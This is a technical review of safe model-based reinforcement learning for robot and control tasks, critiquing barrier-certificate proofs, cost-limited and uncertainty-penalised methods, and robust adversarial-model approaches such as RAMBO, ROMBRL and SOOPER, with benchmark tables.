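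The proof relies on a theorem from *FLAMBE* (2020), a paper on learning models of a restricted class of decision processes. If a model is chosen from N candidates to maximise the likelihood of n recorded runs, then with probability at least 1 − δ, its average squared total variation error, summed over the steps of a run, is at most 2·log(N/δ)/n. Wang and colleagues treat this as a bound on the error itself rather than on its square. An average squared error of 0.0001 allows an average error of 0.01, which is a hundred times larger.

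The proof then uses a lemma stating that if the average of a non-negative random quantity tends to zero, the probability that it equals zero tends to 1. This is false, because a quantity that always equals 1/n has an average that tends to zero but is never zero. The correct conclusion is that the model's error probably becomes small, so the barrier may always rise slightly in the real environment.

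*Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022) uses a condition that allows B to rise by up to r per step on average. The unsafe probability over H steps is then at most η + r·H. The proof is the same as before, except that it adds r to B for every remaining step, so that the total does not rise on average.

Suppose the model of the cart predicts equal chances of moving either way, but the real chance of moving towards the pit is 0.51. Then B(x) = x/10 rises by 0.002 per step on average, and the bound on the probability of falling within 100 steps rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The real probability of ever falling is about 0.119, so the original bound of 0.1 is slightly too low.

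This reasoning also gives a way to repair the proof. Because B lies between 0 and 1, a total variation error of e at some state can raise the real expected value of B by at most e more than the model predicts. Adding up these errors along a real run of T steps and applying the *FLAMBE* theorem gives

unsafe probability ≤ η + √(2T·log(N/δ)/n),

averaged over starting states. This version no longer needs the false lemma or uniform coverage. Only the states that the final policy visits matter, and those are the states in the data if the final policy collected them. That is a considerable improvement, because a policy that avoids the unsafe region would never provide uniform coverage.

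The theorem still requires an enormous amount of data. With a million candidate models, δ = 0.05 and runs of 100 steps, reducing the extra term to 0.01 takes about 34 million runs. If the theorem applied to the unsquared error, about 3,400 runs would be enough.

A neural network belongs to a finite class only because computers store its weights with limited precision. For 10,000 weights of 32 bits each, the formula requires about 440 billion runs. Networks usually learn from far less data than such formulas require, but the proof does not cover that case. The class must also contain the true dynamics exactly, including the distribution of the noise.

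Total variation is also a poor measure of error when the environment has no noise. If the model predicts a single next position that is a millimetre off, the predicted and true distributions do not overlap, so the distance is 1, its maximum. This problem may affect most of the experiments, since Wang and colleagues mention noise in only one of their four tasks.

Even with a perfect model, the method would still assume that the barrier is exact. Mathiesen and colleagues point out that with unbounded noise, the probability of entering any unsafe region over unlimited time is 1. A barrier that never rises on average bounds that probability, so an exact barrier cannot give a bound below 1 for a controller that holds a system near a target under constant Gaussian noise, as in the two-state system in the experiments. Allowing a small average rise per step and limiting the length of the run, as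 Mathiesen and colleagues do, would make a useful bound possible.

Their method also checks a neural barrier at every state. It divides the state space into small regions and computes linear functions that bound the network from above and below in each one. It then uses linear programs to verify the barrier's conditions for a whole region at once. For a vehicle model, it certified a safety probability of 87% with a barrier network of three hidden layers, while the sum-of-squares method gave 0% or failed.

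The dynamics in that work are known, but a learned model is also a function a computer can evaluate, so a similar check could cover the model in the soft-barrier method. The check would have to be extended to handle noise that varies with the state. The number of regions is a harder problem. Mathiesen and colleagues illustrate their bounds on a system with two state variables, using a grid of 320 × 320 regions. With 13 state variables, even 10 divisions per variable would give 10 trillion regions, although their method saves computation by refining only the regions where the bounds are loose.

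### A practical bound from a larger obstacle

Since infinite data are unavailable, Wang and colleagues calculate a second bound after training. They run the final policy in both the model and the real environment and record Δ, the largest distance between corresponding states. They then enlarge the unsafe region by Δ in every direction and train a new barrier for the enlarged region. For example, if the real drone stays within 0.2 m of the simulated one, an obstacle's radius grows from 1 m to 1.2 m. Whenever the real drone hits the original obstacle, the simulated drone is inside the larger one. They report a safety probability of 1 minus the highest value of B on any sampled simulated run.

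Δ comes from a limited number of runs, and the next run could deviate further. If all pairs of runs are independent, the distance for a new pair exceeds the largest of 500 earlier distances with a probability of at most 1/501, so adding 0.2 percentage points to the unsafe probability would account for this possibility.

The new barrier is a more serious weakness because it comes from the same training on averages. A network could output 0.05 outside the enlarged obstacle and nearly 1 inside it. If no sampled run enters the obstacle, the calculated safety probability is then 95%, whatever the real risk. The output bounds a probability only if B also does not rise on average from any state. Wang and colleagues observed B sometimes increasing along a run. A single increase is compatible with a valid barrier, since the condition concerns the average, but they attribute the increases to errors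 in the model and to cases that training did not cover. The reported figures are therefore better read as estimates than as guarantees.

Neither bound covers the learning period, because both concern a fixed final policy and a model fitted to that policy's data, whereas the policy that collects data during training changes every round. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that 1 − η* may be invalid during this period, but they still lower η* throughout to make a safe final policy more likely.

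### Four simulated tasks

The method was tested only in simulation, so the "real" environment was a second simulator with dynamics that the learner did not know.

- In the two-state system, noise affects the second state, and the controller has to bring both states near zero without entering a rectangular unsafe region.
- In the cart-pole task, which has four states, the pole starts tilted and the cart must not go beyond −0.75 on its track.
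- A rocket with 13 states and three thrust forces has to land near the origin and avoid a cylindrical obstacle.
- A drone with 13 states and four rotors has to fly to the origin around a similar obstacle.

The baselines were two model-free methods for CMDPs. PPO-Lagrangian adds an adjustable penalty on cost to a standard policy-gradient method. FOCOPS (first-order constrained optimisation in policy space) also limits the expected cost, and Wang and colleagues gave it a deliberately strict limit. They measured the percentage of safe runs in 500 simulations from random starting states. The table gives averages over five training runs, with standard deviations in brackets where reported.

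| Task | Soft barrier, safe runs | Soft barrier, practical lower bound | PPO-Lagrangian, safe runs | FOCOPS, safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state system | 99.9% (0.09) | 97.6% (1.3) | 98.9% (0.08) | 98.7% (0.18) |
| Cart-pole | 100% | 86.6% (2.9) | 89.3% (5.5) | 84.2% (4) |
| Rocket | 100% | 89.9% (1.6) | 96.4% (6.3) | 100% |
| Drone | 100% | 93.2% (2.2) | 100% | 91% (4.2) |

The soft-barrier method was the safest or tied for safest on every task. It was clearly safer than both baselines on the cart-pole, but FOCOPS matched it on the rocket and PPO-Lagrangian matched it on the drone. Some of the high scores on the rocket task may be due to its geometry, since a straight line from the starting point to the origin misses the obstacle by about two units. In the drone task, the same line clips the obstacle near its top.

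The practical bound was below the measured safe rate every time, as a valid bound should be. This is only weak evidence that the bound is valid, because an invalid calculation could also give numbers below the measured rate.

The returns are less one-sided. Higher numbers, meaning those closer to zero, are better.

| Task | Soft barrier | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state system | −67.3 (4.9) | −66.3 (5.3) | −69.8 (3.2) |
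| Cart-pole | −24.4 (4.7) | −34.1 (6.7) | −15.2 (2.3) |
| Rocket | −143.2 (1.6) | −151.4 (3.6) | −249.1 (1.4) |
| Drone | −847.1 (6.5) | −895.5 (4.3) | −734.1 (3.3) |

FOCOPS achieved higher returns on the cart-pole and the drone, the two tasks where it was least safe. On the rocket, where it was always safe, its return was far lower than those of the other methods. PPO-Lagrangian's small lead on the two-state system is well within the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues accept some loss of return because they put safety first.

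A policy that scores 100% over 500 independent simulations could still have a failure rate as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. A policy that fails with probability q passes all 500 with probability (1 − q)^500, which is still 5% at q = 0.006. For a drone that makes a hundred flights a day, that failure rate could mean a crash about every other day.

The choice of baselines also makes it hard to say what caused the improvement. The soft-barrier method has a learned model, a barrier function and joint training, none of which the baselines have, so its advantage could come from any of them. To isolate the benefit of joint learning, the study would have needed a version that fits the model once and then trains the policy and barrier. A version with the same model but an ordinary cost limit would have shown how much the barrier contributes. Wang and colleagues did not compare their method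 with other model-based methods that enforce hard constraints, because those need known dynamics, a safe backup policy or human intervention.

The cost function may also have put the baselines at a disadvantage. It was negative in safe states, so time spent far from the obstacle could offset a brief visit inside it. A low limit on the expected number of steps in the unsafe region, as in the yard example, would have made the comparison tougher and more informative.

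### Slow training, sudden contact and later methods

Training took about 8 hours for the cart-pole and a day each for the rocket and the drone. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the computation the stochastic model requires, and hoped that a different type of generative model would be faster. They also ruled out tasks with sudden changes in the dynamics, such as a foot striking the ground, because their networks represent continuous functions. This excludes many standard robot benchmarks.

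Zhan and colleagues removed the smoothness requirement in 2023. Their robot receives only images from a front-facing camera, with no advance information about where the hazards are. An encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, a recurrent network predicts how this list will change, and another network predicts whether the state is unsafe. The researchers then train the policy and a barrier-like function together on simulated sequences of these compressed states.

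The experiments compared the method with LAMBDA and Safe-SLAC, two model-based methods that use cost limits, on six Safety Gym tasks, which involve contact. This is closer to the comparison missing from the earlier work. After a million steps of real data, or two million on one task, the new method had fewer violations than both baselines on every task. It also accumulated fewer violations during training on all but one task. Returns were usually similar or better. On a task where a box blocks much of the camera's view, all the model-based methods had lower returns than the model-free ones. The results suggest that a barrier helps even when the competing methods also learn a model, although the methods differ in other ways.

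Zhan and colleagues gave up the formal guarantee, and they say that violations are unavoidable with a single camera and partial information. Their condition also evaluates the barrier at the average next state rather than averaging the barrier over the possible next states. If a robot is equally likely to swerve left or right into one of two posts, its average next position is in the safe gap between them, even though it will hit a post either way. They report training in environment steps, not hours, so the paper does not show whether the method is faster.

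Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the soft-barrier method for needing large amounts of data to train its networks. They estimate the expected value of B after an action without using a network to predict the next state. Their estimate is a weighted sum of B's values at recorded next states, with weights that depend on how similar the recorded states and actions are to the current ones. B is a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions centred on data points. The barrier conditions are then linear in B's weights, so a linear program can find B.

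Their bound, (η + c·T)/ν, allows B to rise by up to c per step and only requires it to reach ν on unsafe states, so it avoids the problems with unbounded noise and the sigmoid output. During exploration, the algorithm also replaces actions that would violate the barrier's conditions. Majumdar and colleagues report better rewards and lower safety costs than popular safe reinforcement learning methods on classic control tasks and on MuJoCo, a simulator that includes contact. Their convergence result assumes that the dynamics belong to a function space that, with the bell-shaped kernel they use, contains only smooth functions. It therefore doesn't cover experiments where contact causes a sudden jump.

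Another response is to give up simultaneous learning. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) calls learning the dynamics and a safe policy at once intractable in practice and splits the problem. A planner first chooses an action for high reward, using a model sampled from those plausible given the data. A second optimisation then corrects that action to make it safe, using a barrier condition that allows for uncertainty in the model. The approximate dynamics are linear in the action, so standard convex solvers can handle this correction without passing each trial action through the learned model.

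The runtime monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* also builds on supermartingales. It starts with a score of 1 and at each step multiplies it by 1 + k·(change in B), where k is a non-negative stake chosen before the step. The monitor raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. If the barrier is valid, the score is itself a supermartingale, so the probability that it ever triggers an alarm is at most 1/20.

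If B starts at 0.05 and rises by 0.02 at every step, it reaches 1 after 48 steps, but with a fixed stake of 1, the alarm comes only after 152 steps. The paper's method adapts the stake to the observed changes so that the alarm comes sooner. In a test on a robot policy that acts on images and language instructions, combining the monitors with a predefined intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs and added an average of 0.43 milliseconds of computation per step.

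## Cost limits and deliberately pessimistic models

Barrier functions and other certificates impose conditions at every state, which are hard to check when the model is a neural network. Most model-based methods for safe control aim only to keep the expected cost within a limit. They alternate between fitting a model and solving a CMDP inside it.

### Three updates in a loop

With M for the model, π for the policy, λ for the Lagrange multiplier and d for the cost limit, each round makes three updates:

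1. Model: M′ = the model with the lowest prediction error on all the data so far.
2. Policy: π′ = π after some steps that raise J(π, M′) − λ·(J_c(π, M′) − d).
3. Multiplier: λ′ = max(0, λ + α·(J_c(π′, M′) − d)), where α is a step size.

The new policy then runs in the real environment, and the data it collects are used in the next model update. Some versions use the measured cost instead of the predicted cost in step 3. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) treats this loop as the basic framework for the field and builds its method, CAP, on it.

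The loop contains one nested problem, because the multiplier depends on the policy, but the model is not part of that problem. The loop alternates between updating the model and updating the policy, holding the other fixed each time, so it has the same weaknesses as the loaded machine described earlier.

### How a policy exploits errors in the predicted cost

Suppose ten candidate policies each have a real cost of 1.2, above the limit of 1, and the model's cost predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each policy then has a 16% chance of appearing to meet the limit. The chance that at least one does is 82%, and the optimiser will then pick a policy that only appears to meet the limit.

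The simplest remedy is to tighten the limit. If the controller requires a predicted cost of at most 0.8, there is only a 21% chance that at least one of the ten candidates passes, but with a hundred candidates the chance is back up to 90%. A fixed margin that was adequate can therefore become too small as the optimiser gets stronger.

Tightening the limit also applies the same margin to every policy, regardless of how accurate the model is in the states that policy visits. Consider a warehouse robot with a cost limit of 10. One policy keeps to familiar aisles and has a predicted cost of 9, accurate to within 0.5. Another cuts through a part of the building the robot has never seen and has a predicted cost of 6, which could be wrong by 7. Tightening the limit to 8 would reject the first policy and accept the second. Keeping the limit at 10 and adding the uncertainty to each predicted cost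 gives 9.5 and 13, so the controller would accept the first policy and reject the second, which is more sensible.

CAP adds such a penalty at every step. It replaces the cost c(s, a) with

c(s, a) + γ·β·u(s, a),

where u(s, a) is at least as large as the model's error for that state and action, and β is the largest possible expected future cost. If a policy's predicted cost stays within the limit after this change, its real cost does too. The proof is a version of the simulation lemma that adds up errors only over the states the policy visits in the model, so the controller can compute the bound before running the policy.

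For environments with finitely many states and actions, Ma and colleagues give a formula for u that makes every policy found during training safe with probability at least 1 − δ:

u(s, a) = √( |S|·ln(4K·|S|·|A|/δ) / (8n) ).

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, K is the number of training episodes, and n is the number of times the pair (s, a) appears in the data. This guarantees safety during learning, but it requires a huge amount of data. With 100 states, 4 actions, δ = 0.05 and a single episode, u is still 1.14 after 100 visits to a pair, although the error it bounds cannot exceed 1. With γ = 0.99 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, the penalty adds less than 1 to the total cost only after about 13 billion visits to every pair. The guarantee also does not cover the first data, which the algorithm collects with a random policy.

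Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can be so large that no policy meets the limit. In practice, they use a penalty of κ/√n and adjust κ after each episode by adding a multiple of the measured cost minus the limit. The controller becomes more cautious after an episode that exceeds the limit and less cautious after one that stays below it. This resembles the multiplier update, but κ sets how much the controller allows for model error, whereas λ sets how much reward it gives up to reduce cost. The adaptive version has no guarantee, because κ rises only after the robot has exceeded the limit. It still had no violations during training in small gridworlds, and in continuous control tasks it needed fewer real samples and had fewer unsafe episodes than model-free methods.

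### A tenfold saving in samples, and its price

Also in 2021, Zanger and colleagues instead limited how much the policy relies on the model. Their bound on a new policy's cost contains the model's largest error over all states, which cannot be measured. They therefore trained several networks on the same data and estimated the error from the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the networks' predictions.

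This estimate controls the length of each simulated run and the share of real data in the policy update. A run ends when the networks' disagreement along it has added up to a set amount, so runs are shorter where the networks disagree more. If the average disagreement is four times the allowed value, at least three quarters of the samples in the update must be real. Mixing in real data dilutes the effect of the model's errors but does not improve the model. The policy update is constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a model-free method that keeps each new policy close to the last one and its estimated cost below the limit.

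Zanger and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks. A four-legged robot had to run past walls without coming too close, a two-legged one had to run behind a moving obstacle, and the four-legged one also had to run in a circle without leaving a corridor. Their method reached the returns of the model-free baselines with 10 to 20 times fewer real samples. They ran it with four random seeds and the baselines with only two. The table gives the total cost, in thousands, that each method incurred before it produced a policy that met the cost limit and reached a set return.

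| Task | Zanger and colleagues | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running past walls | 18 | 527 | 422 | 385 |
| Running behind an obstacle | 58 | 100 | 515 | 223 |
| Running in a circle | 107 | 2,395 | 1,548 | 1,576 |

The method reduces total cost mostly by training for a shorter time. It kept to the limit slightly less consistently than the safe baselines. On the second task, its total cost was only 42% below CPO's, so if it needed a tenth of CPO's samples there, its cost per step was nearly six times as high. Whether a lower total cost justifies a higher cost per step depends on whether damage adds up gradually, like wear on a joint, or a single bad step can destroy the robot.

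Replacing the flexible run length with a fixed schedule often caused the value estimates to collapse, temporarily or permanently. Adjusting the share of real data had a less clear effect. The method did poorly in preliminary tests on Safety Gym. Zanger and colleagues attribute this mainly to the robot seeing only part of the state. Disagreement between networks is also an imperfect warning sign, because networks trained on the same slow driving may all predict that the brakes will work equally well at high speed.

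### A limit that moves with the policy

A planner that searches for actions inside the model needs its own cost limit, and a fixed one is hard to choose. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) found that low limits stopped the robot from exploring, while high ones sharply increased violations. Early in training the policy is unsafe, so the predicted long-term cost of almost every plan is high, and the planner rejects them all under a fixed limit. Looking only three steps ahead lowers the predicted cost, but then a limit of 1 per plan allows about 70 violations in a 200-step episode.

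SPOWL sets its cost limit relative to the current policy. It uses the model to simulate several short action sequences chosen by that policy and averages their predicted return and cost. It then searches for sequences that are at least as good on both measures. The controller chooses the first action of the best plan over the policy's own action only if its estimated long-term return is no lower and its estimated long-term cost is no higher. Planned actions made up over 60% of all actions taken.

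The planner is only as safe as the policy it is trying to beat. If the policy's predicted cost is 20, a plan with a cost of 19 qualifies. The pressure towards a low absolute cost comes from training the policy, which uses an augmented Lagrangian. With Δ for the amount by which the expected cost exceeds its limit, the loss contains

λ·Δ + (μ/2)·Δ²,

as long as λ + μ·Δ is not negative. The multiplier λ then becomes λ + μ·Δ, and the weight μ never decreases. The squared term pushes harder on large violations, and the multiplier removes the small violation that a squared penalty alone would leave.

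Latyshev and colleagues compared SPOWL with several model-free methods and with SafeDreamer, another model-based method with a cost limit. In the tasks, a simulated robot has to reach goals, push a box or press buttons without touching hazards. The final returns and costs are per episode after 5 million real steps.

| Robot and task | SPOWL return | SPOWL final cost | SPOWL cost per 1,000 training steps | SafeDreamer return | SafeDreamer final cost | SafeDreamer cost per 1,000 training steps |
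|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal 1 | 26.9 | 1.5 | 13.3 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 16.0 |
| Point, goal 2 | 13.7 | 4.8 | 28.0 | 5.2 | 0 | 22.1 |
| Point, push | 18.7 | 1.8 | 10.3 | 12.5 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| Point, buttons | 10.0 | 5.4 | 26.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 15.9 |
| Car, goal 1 | 31.3 | 1.0 | 11.3 | 6.6 | 0 | 12.7 |
| Doggo (four legs), goal 1 | 19.0 | 0.3 | 28.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 26.0 |
| Ant (four legs), goal 1 | 38.9 | 2.0 | 27.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 21.8 |

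SPOWL earned much higher returns at a low final cost, whereas SafeDreamer often had zero cost because it had barely learned the task. On the ant, SafeDreamer could not start collecting data properly because it needs episodes of more than 16 steps, and the ant's can end sooner. TD-MPC2, which SPOWL extends, has no safety term. It earned higher returns than SPOWL on every task, with final costs between 34 and 179.

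During 5 million steps of training, however, SPOWL accumulated between about 50,000 and 140,000 units of cost per task, and more than SafeDreamer on five of the seven tasks. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that early training can violate the constraints, so SPOWL is a way to obtain a safe final policy but does not make it safe to train on a real robot.

### Keeping a safe policy in reserve

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) promise safety during learning in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, provided the controller starts with a policy that is already safe. That policy may be slow and clumsy, and it could come from a simulator or recorded data.

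The method, SOOPER, checks each action the learning policy proposes. At step t, it allows the action if

(discounted cost so far) + γ^t·Q(s, a) < d,

where Q(s, a) is a cautious estimate of the future cost if the robot takes this action and then hands control to the safe policy. Otherwise the safe policy acts. Suppose, ignoring the discount, that the limit is 10 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 4. If the model predicts a further cost of 3 and the penalty for uncertainty is 2, the total is 9 and the action goes ahead. If the penalty is 4, the total is 11 and the safe policy takes over. The shield in the joint verification framework looked one step ahead, whereas this check covers the whole remaining run.

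Simulated training uses the same check. A simulated run ends as soon as the safe policy would take over, and the learner then receives a cautious estimate of the return the safe policy would get from there. This rewards the learner for avoiding the takeover when it can safely get a higher return. The cost limit is no longer a separate constraint, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do the training, with no multiplier to adjust.

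The learner also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, so the same uncertainty adds a penalty in the safety check and a reward in the policy search. The two can work together because the bonus leads the robot to uncertain states that pass the check, and the data it collects there shrink the penalty and let it go further.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The theorem assumes that

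- the safe policy meets the limit under every model that was plausible before learning began;
- the noise is Gaussian, and the dynamics, reward and cost are smooth, with known bounds on how quickly they change;
- the model's error bars contain the true dynamics everywhere.

The last assumption is the hardest to check. The practical version uses the disagreement between neural networks as its error bars, as Zanger and colleagues did. The penalty in the theorem is very large. With γ = 0.99, a maximum cost of 1 per step and four state variables, it multiplies the uncertainty by about 300 times a confidence factor, divided by the size of the noise. The guarantee concerns expected cost, so, as in any CMDP, the policy may occasionally visit dangerous states. Wendl and colleagues leave constraints on particular states to future work.

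In experiments, SOOPER started from safe policies trained under slightly wrong dynamics and continued learning under the correct ones. It stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five simulated tasks, and no baseline that also stayed within the limit earned a clearly higher return. SOOPER was then trained on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five repetitions, the car stayed within its cost limit during learning and ended with about twice the reward of its initial policy. This is unusually good evidence for a method of this kind, though the task was small and the initial policy came from a detailed physical simulator.

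### The model as an opponent

Every uncertainty penalty needs an estimate of the model's error, and such estimates can be unreliable for neural networks. A nested formulation offers another way to be cautious. The policy leads, and the follower is the worst model that the data still allow:

maximise over π: the minimum of J(π, M) over all M in U.

The set U contains every plausible model. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to problems of this form, notes that the solution has the highest guaranteed return of any policy across the set. If the real environment belongs to U, the policy's real return is at least the value of the inner problem.

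Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, apply this to offline learning, where the controller has a fixed set of recorded data and cannot collect more. Let M̂ be the model that fits the data best. Their set contains every model for which

the average over the data of TV(M̂, M)² ≤ ξ,

where TV is the total variation distance between the two predictions of the next state and reward. Outside the data, the model can predict anything. In the earlier example of the two corridors, the worst model puts a staircase in the one the robot has never used, so the policy stays in the familiar one.

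Because ξ limits an average, the opponent can also concentrate its changes on rare events. With ξ = 0.0001, it can completely change the outcome of a state-action pair that makes up 0.01% of the data, while leaving everything else unchanged. This is reasonable if the pair appears only once or twice in the data, but less so if it appears a thousand times.

RAMBO finds the opponent by gradient descent. The gradient of the return with respect to the model's parameters φ is

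E[ (r + γ·V(s′) − Q(s, a))·∇_φ log M(s′, r | s, a) ].

The first factor is positive when a simulated transition turns out better than expected. Moving against this gradient makes such transitions less likely and worse-than-expected ones more likely. The algorithm combines this step with a loss for fitting the data, and alternates these model updates with ordinary policy updates. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the combined loss as a Lagrangian relaxation of the limit on the model.

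The theory behind RAMBO also bounds how far the learned policy can fall short of any other policy, provided the data cover the states that the other policy visits. If that policy spends 10% of its time in states that make up 0.1% of the data, the bound can be ten times as large as it would be if the two proportions matched. The bound applies to an exact solution of the nested problem, which alternating gradient steps may not find.

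### Does the policy need to anticipate its opponent?

Chen and colleagues object that RAMBO's alternation treats the two sides as equals, although the worst model depends on the policy. Their method, ROMBRL, makes the policy a proper leader in a Stackelberg game, the game-theoretic name for a leader–follower problem. The follower minimises

L = J(π, M) + λ·(KL(M̂, M) − ε),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the best-fitting model, averaged over the data, and ε is the largest value allowed. Their study compares three updates.

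| Update | Effect of the model's reaction on the policy gradient | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|
| Alternation, as in RAMBO | Left out | Fixed in advance |
| Stackelberg | Included, with λ held fixed | Fixed in advance |
| Constrained Stackelberg | Included, with the reaction of λ | Rises when the model strays too far from the data |

The second and third updates use the hypergradient formula from earlier, with J as the leader's objective and L as the follower's loss. The algorithm approximates the Hessian by a product of a few gradient vectors, which takes much less computation to invert.

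Because the third update did far better than the other two on a simulated walker, Chen and colleagues conclude that the policy must anticipate how the constraint on the model will respond. That conclusion may be too strong. Suppose the model has fully responded and lies at the edge of its allowed set. A small change in the policy then moves the worst model along this edge, which does not change the return at the worst point. The extra term in the third update is therefore zero, and the policy gradient is the same as in plain alternation. The term can help only before the model has fully responded.

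Unlike the first update, the third also adjusts λ during training. The study has no version that adjusts λ without the extra term, so the improvement on the walker could come largely from keeping the model at the right distance from the data.

The convergence claim is also narrow. It relies on a theorem by Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2020) for smooth games without constraints. The theorem shows that players converge to a local equilibrium if they start close enough to it, their gradient estimates are unbiased and their step sizes shrink at suitable rates. For the constrained version, Chen and colleagues require the model to learn much faster than the multiplier, and the multiplier much faster than the policy. Their approximate Hessian makes the gradients biased, so the theorem does not strictly cover the algorithm Chen and colleagues ran.

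The experimental results are stronger than the theory. The first benchmark used twelve datasets from three simulated robots, and random noise with a standard deviation of 5% of each change in state was added to the robots' movements during testing. ROMBRL averaged 77.7 on a scale where an expert scores about 100. MOBILE, a model-based method without an adversarial model, averaged 70.7, and RAMBO averaged 55.8. ROMBRL came first on seven of the twelve datasets.

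For nine of these datasets, there are also scores without noise.

| Method | Score without noise | Score with noise |
|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| MOBILE | 95.9 | 85.3 |
| EDAC (model-free) | 93.0 | 68.3 |
| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 |

A second benchmark used a simulated tokamak, a device that confines hot plasma for nuclear fusion. The controller had to make three properties of the plasma follow recorded targets. ROMBRL's average tracking error was 47.1, compared with 68.3 for the next best method and 167.6 for RAMBO. All results are averages over three random seeds, and the simulator that stood in for the real tokamak was itself a model learned from data.

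### Robust reward is not safety

Neither RAMBO nor ROMBRL has a cost limit. Their opponent lowers the reward, but the model with the lowest reward may not be the most dangerous. Suppose two models of a delivery robot fit the data equally well. In the first, the wheels slip, so the robot is slow and has a return of 60 and a cost of 0. In the second, the wheels grip well, but the robot drifts into a walkway and has a return of 90 and a cost of 5. The first model is the worst case for reward, even though the robot looks perfectly safe in it.

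Safety requires a second worst case:

maximise over π: the minimum of J(π, M) over M in U,

subject to: the maximum of J_c(π, M) over M in U ≤ d.

The two inner problems may have different solutions, so the policy in effect has two followers. A single opponent that minimises J − λ·(J_c − d) can miss the model with the highest cost. With d = 1 and λ = 1, this expression is 61 for the slipping wheels and 86 for the drifting robot, so the opponent selects the slipping wheels. The cost there is below the limit, so the multiplier falls to zero and the loop never selects the drifting robot. A separate opponent that maximises cost would select it immediately.

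This version is harder to solve than an ordinary CMDP, in which return and cost are both linear in how often the policy visits each state and action. That linearity lets Ma and colleagues solve small cases with a linear program. It also supports strong duality, meaning that the best constrained return equals the value of the multiplier problem. When the worst model changes with the policy, the linearity is lost, and the equality that a multiplier method relies on may not hold.

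*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) addresses this problem for finite sets of states and actions. It allows general sets of models, but assumes that the controller can already compute the worst-case value of any policy, which is the lower-level problem. For a neural network model, most of the difficulty is in finding the worst case, which RAMBO's gradient steps only approximate.

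SOOPER contains a smaller version of the same problem. Its safety check uses the highest cost that the safe policy could incur under any plausible model, so the model is a follower that maximises cost. Wendl and colleagues call this maximisation intractable and replace it with the uncertainty penalty, which takes little compute and which they prove is an upper bound on the maximum. A controller that uses the penalty can therefore be safe without finding the worst model, but it is more cautious because the bound may be far above the true worst case.

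### How much caution is too much

Chen and colleagues say that RAMBO is often too conservative because it guards against all possible dynamics. Their method, like RAMBO, maximises the worst case over a set of models around the best fit, so if the formulation were to blame, the same objection would apply to their method. RAMBO's scores do not clearly support the claim either. Its low score without noise is consistent with too much caution, but the score fell another 20% when noise was added, and an overcautious policy should have coped better. Poor solutions of the nested problem would explain both the low score and the drop.

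Rigter and colleagues defend the pessimism by arguing that the model still has to predict the recorded transitions accurately, so the pessimism mainly affects states and actions that the data do not cover. They also found that training the model adversarially was crucial to the performance of RAMBO, which in 2022 outperformed the leading methods on standard benchmarks. Chen and colleagues' method scores about three points below MOBILE in the noiseless case, a small loss that they accept as an expected consequence of robustness. They recommend choosing ε to match the size of the disturbances the controller will meet.

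In simple cases, that choice matters more than the algorithm. The platform from earlier drifts at a rate α and stays safe if the controller's strength θ is at least α. If the control cost is θ² and the true α is 1, the lowest cost of a safe controller is 1. If the data only show that α is at most 1.05, guaranteeing safety raises the cost only slightly, to 1.10. If the data are consistent with any α up to 2, the cost rises to 4.

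The policy's caution also depends on the shape of the set of possible models. Many robust methods choose the worst transition separately in each state, because this makes the worst case easier to compute. For a car on a road with unknown grip, the worst case could then have the tyres slip whenever the car brakes and grip whenever it is about to slide harmlessly onto the verge. No real road behaves like that, so part of the policy's caution protects against environments that cannot exist.

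An overly cautious controller stays that way if its data is fixed, but it can improve if it has a safe way to gather more. SOOPER's initial set of safe policies may exclude the best one, but each episode can reduce the uncertainty and enlarge the set. Strong initial caution is therefore much easier to accept on a real machine, provided that someone can supply a safe policy to start from.

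## When the alternation converges, and what convergence does not guarantee

When a paper reports that a training loop converges, it may mean that the policy and the model stop changing, that they stop at a stationary point of the nested problem, or that the final policy meets its cost limit in the model. Readers may even take it to mean that every policy tried during training was safe in reality. None of these claims implies the next.

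The parameters can converge just because the step size shrinks quickly. If the step size in round k is 1/k² and no gradient is longer than G, the parameters can travel a total distance of at most about 1.64·G, so they will converge even if every gradient points in the wrong direction. The learning curve can therefore flatten before the alternation has solved either problem.

### How fast the hypergradient shrinks

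Reaching a stationary point requires further assumptions. Ghadimi and Wang (2018), in *Approximation Methods for Bilevel Programming*, studied problems where the follower's loss is strongly convex. They gave what they believed were the first bounds on the number of steps or samples such a method needs, for both exact and noisy gradients.

The follower then has only one best response, y*(x), so the leader can treat the whole problem as minimising a single function, Φ(x) = F(x, y*(x)). The usual analysis of gradient descent then applies. Suppose that the hypergradient ∇Φ changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that the leader takes steps of size 1/L using an estimate of ∇Φ that is wrong by at most b. Each step lowers Φ by at least (‖∇Φ‖² − b²)/(2L). Since Φ cannot fall below its minimum, K leader updates give

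average of ‖∇Φ‖² ≤ 2L·(Φ_start − Φ_min)/K + b².

With L = 1, a start 50 units above the minimum and exact hypergradients, 10,000 updates are enough to bring the average squared norm down to 0.01.

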